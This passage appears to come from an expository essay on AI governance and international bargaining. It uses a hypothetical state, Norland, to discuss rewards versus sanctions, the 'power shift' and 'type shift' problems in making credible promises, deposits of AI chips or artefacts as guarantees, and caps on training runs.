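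The members could offer a reward without making a threat. *Economic Rewards versus Economic Sanctions in International Relations* compares rewards and threatened sanctions mathematically. It finds that threatened sanctions do at least as well when the sender knows the target's motives, but that rewards can do better when it doesn't. Norland might bluff with either method, exaggerating its interest in a training run to get a bigger reward, or exaggerating its determination so that the members won't threaten it.

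### Promises that AI could outgrow

All these methods assume that a promise made now will still hold later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asked how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. They found two problems, and Norland would consider both when listening to the regime's strongest members.

They call the first the power shift problem. AI could make a country so much stronger that its present behaviour would be a poor guide to its later behaviour, and a penalty that would restrain it today might then seem trivial. In their model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it. Suppose a member deposits assets worth 50 as a guarantee that it will leave Norland alone. The guarantee holds if the member could gain 20 by dominating Norland,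 but fails if powerful AI raises that gain to 500. Ordinary sacrifices made to show good intentions fail as well, because an aggressive state would gladly make them, wait until it had the advantage, and then attack.

The type shift problem is a stronger version of Jervis's point that leaders change their minds and cannot bind their successors. Powerful AI makes the problem worse, because leaders who sincerely intend to leave Norland alone may become more ambitious once AI lets them gain more. No test of their sincerity today can rule this out. Patell and Guest suggest that ongoing diplomacy can help by giving rivals new evidence as aims change, but they regard it as a supplement to stronger measures.

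One such measure is for a country to deposit something valuable with another country. The United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Money would be a poor deposit, because AI might make the depositing country enormously rich. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful. They admit that a sufficiently powerful state might take its deposit back, though it would have to do so before the host could destroy it. They also admit that governments are very unlikely to agree to such deposits today.

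They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it first, or whether the United States would use that advantage to attack. Partial reassurance could be enough to keep such a rival from going to war. A rival that expects to catch up also needs the promise to hold only until then. China might reason this way, but Norland probably could not, because it has little prospect of catching up with either power.

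The most convincing assurance for Norland would probably be a cap that the strongest members also obeyed, since this would slow the shift in power itself. If those members kept training larger models while forbidding Norland to do so, Norland would have less reason each year to trust their promises.
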